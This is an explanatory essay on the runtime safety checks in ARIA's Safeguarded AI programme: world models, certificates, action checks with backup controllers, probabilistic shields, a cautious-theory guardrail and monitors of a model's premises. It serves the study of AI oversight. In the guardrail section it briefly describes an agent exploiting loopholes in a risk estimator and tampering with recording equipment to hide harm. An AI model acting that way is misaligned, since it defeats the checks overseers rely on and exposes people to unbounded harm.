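# Runtime checking and re-verification of the world model in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

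## The gatekeeper, its world model and the guarantee it aims at

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. Its original aim was to let advanced AI systems run critical operations, such as an electricity grid or a supply chain, with a mathematical proof that the risk of harm stays below an agreed limit. ARIA's launch announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), put the budget at £59 million over four years. David Dalrymple, the first programme director, published the founding document, which ARIA calls a programme thesis, in February 2024. Nora Ammann, by then the director, restated it in May 2026, after the programme changed course in 2025. The work is due to finish at the end of 2027.

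Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, aimed for AI tools or controllers that would beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. Full deployment in that domain had to be worth billions of pounds. His first example was balancing the electricity grid, which according to ARIA cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/3, so a saving of one per cent would exceed the programme's whole budget. Ammann, in version 2.0 of the thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, has a broader aim. She wants tools that let AI agents produce verified software, models and controllers very quickly, and she puts cybersecurity first and power grids later. Both documents use the same basic vocabulary of world models, specifications and certificates.

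Developers usually evaluate an AI model by giving it a finite set of questions and estimating how often it answers unsafely. If the rate is low enough, they release the model. Dalrymple argues for proof because passing such a test shows very little, even though a single bad answer is enough to establish a problem. Users will phrase things in ways the evaluators never tried, and will build software that calls the model repeatedly. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke unsafe behaviour, has the same weakness, since nobody can try everything. Dalrymple wanted a statement about every situation the system might meet, and he calls the machinery that would produce one a "gatekeeper".

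### From world model to certificate

The approach relies on a *world model*, a mathematical description of the states the environment can be in and how they change. One example is power dispatch, which means deciding from minute to minute how much each power station and battery should produce. A state of the grid would list the demand in each region, the output of each station, the charge in each battery and the load on each line. The model would also describe how these quantities change when the dispatcher raises a station's output or a line fails.

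*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI system will observe. The distinction between state and observation matters because a grid dispatcher works from meter readings, which can be wrong. The paper does not require a complete model of the world. A model for dispatch needs the capacity of the lines but can leave out what people do with the electricity.

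Without a world model, a proof can only relate an AI system's inputs to its outputs. Such a proof can show, for example, that a small change in an image will not change a classifier's answer, but it cannot show that a hospital will keep its power, because that claim is about wires and turbines. With a world model, a proof can address such claims, but the guarantee then depends on how accurately the model describes them. Dalrymple treats the world model as the root of trust for the whole approach and therefore insists that teams of people audit it, so engineers must be able to read the language it is written in.

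A *safety specification* is a formal statement of what must not happen in the world model, usually with an upper limit on its probability. For the grid, it might require the probability that supply falls short of demand during the next hour to be below 1 in 10,000. Supply and demand must then be variables in the model, and a harm that the model has no variable for cannot appear in the specification. For example, if the model doesn't represent patients who use ventilators at home, no proof can give a guarantee specific to them.

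Somebody then has to show that a given controller meets the specification. For a neural network in charge of a grid, this is a hard mathematical problem, and Dalrymple wants to leave it to powerful AI systems that nobody needs to trust. Such a system would produce a *certificate*, which is data that a much simpler program, the *proof checker*, can use to confirm the claim. One kind he lists is the barrier certificate, which in its simplest form is a function that assigns a number to every state of the world model. The number is zero or less in every state where the system can start, is above zero in every unsafe state, and never rises while the system runs. If a function has these properties, the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one. Checking the properties takes far less work than finding the function, which may require an enormous search.

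Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find and easy to recognise, and they estimate that a proof checker needs a few hundred lines of code. People can read that much code and even prove the checker correct, but they cannot use it to find out whether the world model resembles the world. Ammann observes that as AI takes over more of the proof work, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

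Dalrymple later loosened what may count as a certificate. The subtitle of his thesis changed from "constructing guaranteed safety" in the earlier text to "Constructing safety by design" in the revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The revision also admits risk estimates that are guaranteed only to approach the true value as the calculation continues, provided that an adversarial search for the worst cases accompanies them. If the proof checker accepts a proof that the risk is at most 0.01%, that bound holds in the model, whereas an estimate of 0.01% that will eventually become accurate may still be too low when the operator relies on it.

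### Probabilities and ranges

The phrase "a set of probability distributions" is an important part of the definition of a world model.

Suppose a grid operator has decades of records showing that a 400-megawatt power station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given hour. Dalrymple calls this kind of uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, Bayesian. Suppose the operator can also defend a range of 0 to 300 megawatts for the demand that electric cars add, because there are only so many chargers. If a new tariff has just made all the old charging data useless, the operator has no basis for saying how likely any value in that range is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

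Suppose the dispatcher holds 500 megawatts of reserve, meaning capacity that can start producing at once, to cover both the loss of the station and the cars' demand. Supply then falls short only if the station fails while the cars draw more than 100 megawatts.

A modeller could treat every charging load between 0 and 300 megawatts as equally likely. The load would then exceed 100 megawatts two thirds of the time, and the risk of a shortfall would be two thirds of 1 in 1,000, or about 0.067% per hour. A modeller who keeps the range instead has to consider each value separately. The risk is zero for loads up to 100 megawatts and 0.1% for anything higher. Because the risk has no single value, the proof has to hold for the worst case, which is 0.1%. If the specification sets a limit of 0.08%, the controller passes on the first calculation and fails on the second, although both modellers have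 the same information.

The first modeller's figure depends on a choice that nothing in the data supports. Assuming that every number of megawatts is equally likely gives a different risk from assuming that every hour at which drivers might plug in is equally likely. Dalrymple argues more generally in an appendix that some spaces of possibilities have no probability measure, or even a natural candidate for what "uniform" would mean. He therefore wants a modelling language that can express both kinds of uncertainty together. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend ranges above all for human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and accurate, so they propose listing a class of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for each one.

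Using ranges costs money. To satisfy the second modeller, the dispatcher has to pay for 700 megawatts of reserve, enough for the station and the highest charging load together. A realistic range for what people might do can also be so wide that no controller passes, in which case the method gives a correct answer but no usable system.

### The guarantee, read in words

With these pieces in place, the formula at the centre of the 2024 thesis is short. Dalrymple draws it partly as a picture. In symbols and words it comes to this:

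∀C ∈ I: P(the trajectory of the AI system in C is unsafe) ≤ p

C is one environment the system might be in, together with its starting conditions. I is the *set of environments*, meaning all the deployment conditions that the world model allows and the proof must cover. A trajectory is the whole course of events after the system starts. The guarantee is that, for every environment C in I, the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most p.

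An evaluation averages over the questions somebody thought of, whereas this guarantee has to hold in every environment. The formula averages only over chance within one environment, such as whether the station fails, and takes the worst case across environments, such as how much the cars draw. There are infinitely many charging loads between 0 and 300 megawatts, so no test could run through them all. A one-line proof covers them all, because the reserve of 700 megawatts is enough for the loss of the station plus 300 megawatts of charging, and therefore for the loss of the station plus any smaller load.

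The formula leaves open what "unsafe" means. Dalrymple offers a sample specification to fill the gap, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

P over ω (∃v: Harmed(v) under AIController and not Harmed(v) under DoNothing) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one complete outcome of the unknowns, such as which station fails and when, how the wind blows, and who plugs in a car. For each ω, the world model runs twice, once with the AI controller in charge and once with a controller that does nothing. The outcome counts against the AI if at least one person v is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The probability of such outcomes must stay below 1 in 10,000.

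If a storm brings down a line and the district loses power in both runs, the outage does not count against the AI, which seems right. The condition also does not offset harms with benefits. If a controller spares a thousand people a power cut but causes one for a single person who would otherwise have kept power, it violates the condition for that ω, because one such person is enough. Whether this is desirable depends on one's ethics, but it is at least awkward for an electricity grid, where operators sometimes cut off one district to save the rest.

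The do-nothing run is a more serious difficulty. On a grid that depends on its controller, doing nothing means no dispatch at all, which soon leaves a large part of the country without power and harms nearly everyone. An AI controller that blacked out half the country would then hardly violate the specification, since most of its victims would have lost power anyway. The formula is a meaningful constraint only if DoNothing stands for a sensible baseline, such as the dispatch that human operators would have carried out. Dalrymple does ask that application areas have an existing controller for comparison, but his purpose is to measure performance.

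Dalrymple and colleagues sketch another definition of harm that avoids this problem. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative action would have led to a better one. A blackout that competent dispatch would have prevented therefore counts as harm, regardless of what doing nothing would have led to. This definition requires someone to choose the default level and the value of each outcome, and the paper presents it as a starting point that would be hard to implement in a complex model. Ammann still uses the do-nothing comparison as her example of a specification.

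The figure 10⁻⁴ is also meaningless without a length of time. If the trajectory covers a year, a controller that just meets the limit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such harm in that year. If it covers only an hour, the chance of causing such harm at least once in a year of 8,760 hours rises to about 58%, assuming the hours are independent.

### Outside the set of environments

In the earlier example, the dispatcher holds 700 megawatts of reserve, and the proof checker has accepted a certificate covering every charging load from 0 to 300 megawatts. One cold evening, the cars draw 350 megawatts. If the station fails then, the grid will need 750 megawatts but have only 700, so the hourly risk of a shortfall is 1 in 1,000, ten times the specification's limit.

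A *proof premise* has failed, meaning a proposition about the environment on which the certificate relies, in this case that charging never exceeds 300 megawatts. The proof is still valid, and the checker would accept the same certificate again that evening. Dalrymple typically wants to certify properties of the form "if condition A holds at one time, then the probability of B at a later time lies within a stated range". If A does not hold, the statement is still true but implies nothing about B. The probability p measures only the risk inside I and excludes the chance that the world leaves I, however small p may be.

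The obvious remedy is to widen I. Dalrymple and colleagues build this into their definition of a guaranteed safe system. They say the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err towards allowing too much. For the dispatcher, a range up to 500 megawatts would have covered the cold evening, but it would have required 900 megawatts of reserve all year round. Widening I moves its boundary outwards, but someone still has to guess where to put it.

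### Three checks that share a name

Several different procedures go under the heading of verification in this literature, and each of them lets different harms through.

The pre-deployment check requires a certificate for the whole trained system. It can reject a controller for which nobody finds an acceptable proof, so it will also reject some controllers that are safe but hard to reason about. It relies on the specification, on I, and on the running software being the same mathematical function as the network in the proof. In the thesis, Dalrymple lists a tool for ensuring this last condition only as a stretch goal. In the cold-evening example, the controller has an acceptable certificate and passes this check, but the cars draw 350 megawatts, the station fails and the lights go out.

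An *action check* happens later, during operation, and covers one action or plan at a time. Before the controller's instruction goes out, a verifier works out whether it is acceptably safe from the present state. If the 400-megawatt station has just failed and most of the reserve is already running, the verifier can block an instruction to take a second station down for maintenance, even though the same instruction would have been harmless an hour earlier. The controller itself doesn't need prior certification, which helps when, as Dalrymple notes in the revised thesis, proving every possible case in advance would take exponential computation. His example is the black-box simplex architecture, in which a simpler backup controller takes over when a check fails.

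But the verifier's calculations rely on the world model and an estimate of the present state. Suppose a battery provides 200 of the 700 megawatts of reserve, and the model specifies that it can run for an hour at full power. Its cells have aged, and it now lasts ten minutes. Every instruction that relies on the battery still passes the action check. When the station fails, the battery runs out after ten minutes, leaving the grid 200 megawatts short of the planned reserve.

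A *model monitor* compares incoming data with the world model, especially with the premises of the proof. It would raise an alarm at the reading of 350 megawatts, which neither of the other checks can flag. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could disable the AI system after such an alarm, but that a trustworthy backup must then take over, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. The monitor depends on sensors that measure the right quantity, correctly and in time.

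Even with accurate sensors, the monitor detects only errors in the world model, not unsafe actions. Suppose a controller without a certificate sends too much power down one line. The line overheats and disconnects, as the model predicts, and a district loses its supply. The monitor reports nothing, because every reading agrees with the model.

Adding an action check to a certified controller gives limited extra protection, because both rely on the same world model and an error in that model can make both fail at once. Only the model monitor tests the model against data. Ammann therefore lists monitoring as defence in depth, an extra layer of protection in case the assumptions behind a proof are false.

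### Where the gate stands

ARIA's short summary describes the gatekeeper as "an AI system tasked with understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents". The workflow diagram in the 2024 thesis does not show what most readers will picture from this description, a guard who stands between the AI and the world and inspects each output as it appears.

Dalrymple's diagram starts with a pretrained frontier model, which is copied several times. Some copies, which he would keep at roughly human ability, help people write the specification and the world model. They draw on deliberations about risks and benefits, conversations with scientists, published papers and measurements. They propose changes as patches, and people review every patch. On the other side of the diagram, where the AI may be far beyond human ability, a proof search looks for certificates while a training process shapes the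 controller to make proofs about it easier to find. The certificate then goes to a proof checker, and if the checker returns "True" for the guarantee formula, the operator deploys the proven system. The last part of the diagram shows nothing between the AI system and its deployment environment.

The gate in the diagram is the pre-deployment check. Groups of stakeholders also make their decision before deployment, using the proven numbers to decide for or against each new deployment.

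The picture of the gatekeeper as a guard has some basis. Dalrymple opens the thesis by calling the gatekeeper a targeted AI that keeps an agent within agreed guardrails. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the verifier must approve any output of the AI system, and add in a footnote that their family of approaches includes verification both in advance and during operation. In the thesis, however, verification during operation is one of three suggested routes to a certifiable controller. The other two use the verifier in training, either to feed counterexamples back to the controller or to steer it away from bad actions while it learns.

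The later texts put more emphasis on checks during operation. In the revision, Dalrymple writes of verifying "a given action or plan" and calls for a backup policy to switch to when verification of the main policy fails. Two years later, Ammann describes two kinds of application for physical systems. One is a planning tool whose recommendations come with guarantees relative to a formal model. The other is an automated system made up of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together, so the safety proof has to cover the runtime check too. Dalrymple had noted in 2024 that such a proof can work by induction. If the backup controller can reach safety from the current state, and the verifier allows only actions after which the backup controller very likely still can, the same argument applies at the next step.

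## Checking each action and switching to a backup controller

A small numerical example shows this induction at work. Let x be the level of a store, such as a water tank, counted from the halfway mark, so that x is negative when the store is less than half full. At each step a controller adds an amount u, or removes it if u is negative. Unplanned inflows and withdrawals then change the level by a further amount w, which the world model limits to between −1 and 1. The next level is therefore:

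x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 1

The store is safe while |x| ≤ 10. Its main controller is an unverified neural network. The backup controller always moves the level towards zero by 3 units, or exactly to zero if the level is closer than that.

Suppose the level is 6 and the network proposes u = +2. At worst, the disturbance adds 1 and brings the level to 9, so the verifier allows the action. If the network proposes u = +4, the level could reach 11, so the verifier rejects the action and the backup controller lowers the level to between 2 and 4 instead.

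The next level must be in range, and the backup controller must also be able to recover from it. Here it can recover from anywhere in the range, because even from the edge, x = 10, it brings the level to at most 10 − 3 + 1 = 8. If it stays in charge, the level in the worst case goes on to 6, 4, 2 and 1, then stays within 1 of the middle. The verifier can therefore allow u whenever |x + u| + 1 ≤ 10.

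If the store's level is in range now, it will stay in range at every later step. When the verifier admits the network's action, the admission rule guarantees that the next level is in range. When the verifier rejects the action, the backup controller acts, and the next level is at most 8 from the middle, which is also in range. The same argument then applies to each later step. It holds however the network chooses its actions, so it covers a badly trained network and even one trained to make the tank overflow. The argument requires |w| ≤ 1, which both the admission rule and the backup controller's recovery assume.

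This simple rule works only because the backup controller acts at once. If its pump needed one step to start, the verifier would have to reject u = +3 at level 6. That action leads to at most 10, which is in range, but the level could then reach 11 while the pump starts. The verifier could still allow +2, after which the worst-case levels are 9, 10 and 8. Most physical systems have some delay or momentum, so a verifier usually has to check states beyond the next one.

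### The black-box simplex architecture

Engineers call this kind of arrangement a simplex architecture. The original version dates from the 1990s and consists of an unverified main controller, a backup controller and a decision module that chooses between them. Its designers have to prove in advance that the backup controller and the switching rule are correct. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that a standard calculation can produce both for linear systems, but that no direct method exists for nonlinear ones. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control machinery.) Their own version, the one that Dalrymple cites, does the proving during operation. Each step runs as follows:

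1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan, which is a list of commands that starts with the proposed one and continues with its own attempt to reach safety.
3. The decision module checks whether the plan is *permanently safe*. The system must stay within its limits if it carries out the whole plan and then repeats the last command for ever, whatever disturbances the model allows.
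4. If the plan passes, the decision module stores it in place of the old one. If the plan fails or the time runs out, the old plan stays.
5. The decision module sends out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

If the new plan passes, the system sends the main controller's command. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed. For example, if the decision module accepts a plan of ten commands at step 20 and rejects the new plans at steps 21 and 22, the system carries out the second and third commands of the step 20 plan. Control returns to the main controller as soon as a new plan passes.

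Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module accepts only such plans. If the backup controller produces a bad plan, the decision module rejects it and the system keeps its stored plan. The proof is again by induction. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start, and so is any plan that replaces it. After the system carries out the first command of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. A timeout does no harm because the system already has a proven plan stored.

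A decision module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so the paper adds a second one. Under the second theorem, the main controller's command is used at every step if that controller only proposes commands from which the system can recover, the backup controller finds a permanently safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every such plan. Real components will not fully meet these conditions, and only experiments can show how often the backup plan has to take over.

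The stored list of commands is fixed, so it cannot respond to disturbances. In the store, disturbances of up to 1 per step add up. After 11 steps the level could be as much as 11 above or below the planned one, and a band that wide doesn't fit into the safe range. No fixed list is permanently safe for this store, so its backup controller has to measure the level and react. Dalrymple describes the architecture with a backup controller instead of a list. He requires recovery only to be very likely, so his proof is about probabilities and not about all disturbances.

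### Robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture in two sets of simulations. In one, robots start evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each has to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another. Every 0.3 seconds, the main controller optimises a route towards the targets and the backup controller optimises a route outwards, away from the crowd. The researchers limited the number of optimisation iterations to make both controllers unreliable.

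At the 11th step of the run with seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the robots moved apart by following the stored plan. The researchers did not let the system switch back to the main controller for the rest of that run. With twelve robots, they did allow this, and the decision module rejected ten plans before all the robots arrived. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units. Ten rejections in one run are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the system can switch back and forth and still finish its task.

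For seven robots with noisy sensors, the check took less than 1% of the time between decisions. A laptop calculated every position the robots might reach in about 1.5 milliseconds, or about 2 milliseconds when small disturbances affected each step. However, the robots obey simple linear equations, for which efficient methods exist.

The other simulations used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter, with 16 variables per aircraft and a decision every two seconds. The main controller sent all the aircraft straight across a circle, on course to collide in the middle. The backup controller used neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, and the researchers compared the results with those of the networks alone.

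| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with decision module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe but sent them all on wide detours. The decision module intervened only as much as needed to meet the 1,500-foot requirement, so the aircraft flew much straighter. The paper does not give the number of switches in these runs.

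The laptop simulated a single aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, a minute of flight would take about 16 seconds, eight times the interval between decisions. The system would remain safe because the stored plan stays in force when a check runs out of time, but the main controller would rarely be in control. A power grid would have the same problem, since it has far more than 240 variables.

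In all these tests, the decision module made its predictions with the same model that simulated the world. The results therefore show that the method works when the model is right, and how much it interferes in that case.

### Limits on probability

In April 2025 ARIA called for proposals for the machine-learning area of Dalrymple's programme, which it later cancelled. It wanted a way to verify that a given action or plan is safe. Because the world model is uncertain, the verifier might produce only an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and the system would reject any action or plan whose bound exceeded a threshold. The main controller, which ARIA calls a policy, was to perform well and have safety guarantees for a limited number of steps ahead. The backup policy could perform worse but needed stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations. ARIA was interested mainly in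 harm that the AI system itself would cause, and let applicants choose their methods.

Safety over a finite horizon is a weaker requirement than permanent safety. In the example of the store with the slow pump, a verifier that looks only one step ahead allows u = +3 at level 6, since the level will be at most 10. If the level reaches 10 and control passes to the backup controller, the next disturbance can push the level to 11 before the pump starts, so the store can overflow even though every check was correct. Checking a finite horizon is enough only if the plan ends in a state from which the backup controller can keep the system safe.

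A separate problem is that the threshold for each action must be much lower than the overall risk limit, because small risks add up over many actions. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a day with one action per minute, the verifier would have to limit the risk of each action to about 1 in 14 million.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, know this problem from their work on *shields*, which are components that block or replace unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses a relative limit instead of a fixed one. The method calculates the lowest achievable probability of a violation after each possible action, and the shield blocks an action if this probability is too many times higher than it is for the safest action. If the permitted factor is two and the safest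 action carries a 2% risk, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 4%. The safest action always passes this test, so the controller always has at least one action available, which a fixed threshold cannot ensure.

But such a shield does not limit the risk of the whole run, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.) The paper also proves, more generally, that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of harm and leave alone every controller that already stays within that limit.

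Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the system into one of two rooms. In each room, one action causes certain harm and another causes none, and the specification allows harm with a probability of up to 50%. A controller that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but one that takes it in both causes harm every time. When the system is in one room, nothing that has happened so far shows what the controller would have done in the other. A shield that allows the harmful action in both rooms is unsafe, and a shield that blocks it in either room interferes with a controller that takes it only in that room and so meets the limit.

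This conflict arises when the specification tolerates some risk, as ARIA's does. It does not arise in the store, where the specification forbids any overflow that is possible under the model, so the admission rule can permit every action that keeps the level in range. Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. One shield assumes the worst case for everything it has not observed, and in their experiments it was as restrictive as a shield that tolerates no risk. Another starts out strict and becomes more permissive as it processes records of past states and actions. It keeps the guarantee throughout but can need a very large number of records.

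### Certificates and estimates

ARIA named two ways to obtain the bound on an action's risk, one of which is a certificate. For u = +2 at level 6, the certificate is little more than the sum 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. For an instruction to a power grid, the search for a proof may take longer than the operator can wait. The verifier then rejects the instruction and the backup policy takes over, so a slow search reduces the system's performance but not its safety.

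The other way is *amortised inference*. Developers train a neural network in advance on many cases to estimate quickly, in one pass, a probability that would otherwise take a long calculation. The estimate is guaranteed to be right only in the limit of unlimited computation, so in practice it can be too low and let a dangerous action through. A failed search hands control to the backup policy, but the network always produces a number, so there is no similar failure to trigger the switch.

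If the verifier combines certificates for 99 actions with an estimate for the hundredth, there is no proven limit for all 100. Another objective in the same call describes a better combination, in which neural networks guide an exact algorithm towards the answer. A bad guess by the network then wastes time, but the algorithm still does the reasoning.

### A bound from cautious theories

Both approaches need a way to turn uncertainty about the world into a bound on risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive such a bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They start with a collection of *theories*, each a complete probabilistic description of the world, and assume that one of them is true without knowing which. Averaging the theories' forecasts fails if the true theory is in the minority. Following the theory that predicts the most harm is safe, but a single implausible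 theory could then block every action. So they weigh the theories by plausibility and follow the most pessimistic one that is still credible.

The plausibility of a theory is its posterior probability. This is its starting probability multiplied by the probability it assigned to the data, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the theories add up to 1. The true theory's posterior can fall for a while when the data are misleading, but it is unlikely to fall far. If the true theory starts with probability P, then for any positive δ, the chance that its posterior ever drops below δ × P is at most δ.

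This follows because 1 divided by the true theory's posterior does not grow on average. Bengio and colleagues explain the step using share prices. If a share's price doesn't grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, people could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it when it reached that price.

The action check, called the guardrail, keeps every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. The combined posterior is never more than 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α stays in the set. If α is smaller than δ × P, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest risk of an action under any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true risk. The guardrail rejects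 the action if this highest risk exceeds a threshold. The derivation does not set the threshold, which depends on how much risk is judged acceptable.

Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of 0%, 5% and 50%. The weighted average is 0.95%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action under a threshold of 1%. With α = 0.05, the set contains the theories at 90% and 9%. The highest risk among them is 5%, which exceeds the threshold, so the guardrail rejects the action.

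That choice of α gives only a weak guarantee, and a strong one requires including theories that the data have nearly ruled out. If the true theory had a prior probability of 10%, then α = 0.05 requires δ to be above 0.5, so the bound is guaranteed to hold only with a probability of less than one half. To reach 95%, α has to be below 0.005. The theory at 1% then joins the set and raises the bound to 50%.

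Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a small game. An agent chooses up to 25 times among ten actions with unknown rewards, and if a reward exceeds a certain level, the game "explodes" and ends. The most attractive actions are therefore also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible theories about the rewards, all equally likely at the start. The researchers averaged the results over 10,000 games:

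- With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little.
- With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died.
- With α in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and at values that small the guardrail rejects nearly everything. The guarantee is pessimistic, since at larger values of α the bound was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low when α was large.

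The researchers also tried a guardrail that used the true probabilities, which no real system could have. With a 10% threshold, the agent still died often, because taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each gives a 93% chance of death. If a guardrail rejected all ten actions, the game ended. Grid operators don't have that option, so ARIA's version also needs a backup policy.

Scaling this up is an open problem. A realistic collection of theories is far too large to go through before each action, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posteriors and find the cautious theories. This reintroduces the errors of amortised inference. They ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the estimator. An agent that compares thousands of profitable actions will tend to pick those whose risk the network underestimates, even if the network is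 accurate on average.

Data about harm can also be misleading. As long as the recording equipment works, the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that the equipment has recorded harm make the same predictions, so more data won't help distinguish them. An agent could avoid recorded harm by tampering with the equipment. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories in its set until the first tampering. If the correct theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block it.

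### Why shields are hard to build into training

A controller that learned without its verifier may propose unsafe actions all the time, and the backup controller would then choose most of the actions. It would be better to train the controller with the verifier in place. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each in the direction that improves a score, so the score has to change smoothly. The store's admission rule has a sharp cutoff. At level 6 it admits +3 and refuses +3.01, with no indication of which way the network should adjust.

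Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, solve this with a differentiable shield, whose output changes smoothly enough for such training. The shield multiplies the controller's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the store is at level 6, the controller chooses +2 or +4 with equal probability, and the disturbance is as likely to be positive as negative. Adding 2 is always safe, and adding 4 is safe half the time. The shield changes the probabilities to two thirds for +2 and one third for +4, which reduces the risk of an overflow from 25% to about 17%.

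An action check would have reduced it to zero. Yang and colleagues prove that their shield never makes a controller less safe, but the shield only makes dangerous actions rarer and doesn't rule them out. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) presents this as an advantage because the controller also learns from its unsafe actions. Allowing unsafe actions may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in a control room.

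Dalrymple would need a shield that is differentiable, fast enough for real-time use and sound, meaning it never approves anything the specification rules out. He doubts this is feasible for any nontrivial world model. Existing shields partly support his doubt. Jansen and colleagues can look up their risk figures quickly during operation, but only because they calculate them beforehand, on a part of the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the whole. Yang and colleagues' proposed shield avoids the full model by using a simpler one that covers only safety. It can look several steps ahead if the simpler model includes the future steps, but these may be cumbersome to specify exactly, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026). Dalrymple says a breakthrough would be exciting. Until then, he suggests using existing shields to adjust the rewards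 during training, alongside runtime checks or proofs completed in advance.

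## Checking incoming data against the world model

If a pipe bursts and drains 2 units per step from the store, the admission rule and the proof of recovery still rely on the old limit of 1. A model monitor can detect the error from the gauge readings.

### What ARIA asked for

The 2024 thesis has two passages on model monitors. In a list of tasks for user interfaces, Dalrymple asks for checks that incoming data agree with the model of the environment, "especially the propositions claimed about it in a safety proof". In the part on training controllers, he proposes monitoring functions of the sensor inputs and state estimates that are used in the certificate. He recommends this even for a network with a complete proof, because the real environment may differ from the modelled one in a way that matters for safety. Dalrymple kept both in his revision.

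In February 2025 ARIA invited software developers to build the interfaces. Its call gives monitoring as an example of what they would have to design, but omits the clause about propositions in the proof. ARIA planned to judge the interfaces by reviews from the programme's other teams. It set no target for how quickly a monitor should detect an error in the model or how many false alarms it could raise.

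In May 2026 Ammann described monitoring as defence in depth. She wants interfaces that check observations against the model and draw people's attention to anomalies. She doesn't mention the propositions in the proof either. By then ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning area, which included the part of the programme that was to monitor quantities from the certificate.

The missing clause is weak evidence of a decision to retreat from checking the premises of proofs to looking for anomalies in general, because the shorter wording is only a one-line entry in a list. That wording is also broader, since the premises of a proof are part of the model. The cancellation cannot explain why the clause disappeared, because it was already missing in February 2025, two months before ARIA called for proposals in the machine-learning area.

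But the newer wording, unlike the 2024 wording, does not specify which statements developers should monitor first. A model of a power grid contains far more statements than anyone can monitor, and an error in a statement that the proof never uses does not affect the guarantee. Ammann wants tools that reveal hidden assumptions, but she lists them under auditing and does not connect them with monitoring.

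### From certificate to alarm

Building a monitor in the 2024 sense starts with the certificate. The developer lists every proposition about the environment that the proof relies on. For the store, the list includes at least these:

- The next level is x + u + w, and nothing else changes it.
- The disturbance w is never larger than 1 in either direction.
- The pumps deliver exactly the amount u that the controller orders.
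- The gauge shows the true level.

The developer then looks for a measurable quantity that would reveal a failure of each premise. No instrument measures w, which is the sum of all unplanned inflows and withdrawals. But the monitor has the level before and after the step and the controller's order, so it can calculate

r = new level − old level − u

If the other premises hold, r equals w, and the monitor should raise an alarm when r is above 1 or below −1. Suppose the level is 6 and the controller adds 2. A new reading of 7.4 gives r = −0.6 and no alarm, while a reading of 9.3 gives r = 1.3 and an alarm. The alarm doesn't show which premise failed, because a pump that delivered 3.3 units instead of 2 would have produced the same reading as a disturbance of 1.3.

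Real gauges are imprecise. If each reading can be wrong by 0.2, r can be wrong by 0.4, and the developer has to choose between two alarm limits. With a limit of 1.4, every alarm proves that a premise is false, but the monitor can miss a disturbance of 1.8. With a limit of 0.6, the monitor catches every disturbance above 1 but raises many alarms in normal operation. A safety argument that relies on the absence of alarms needs the lower limit.

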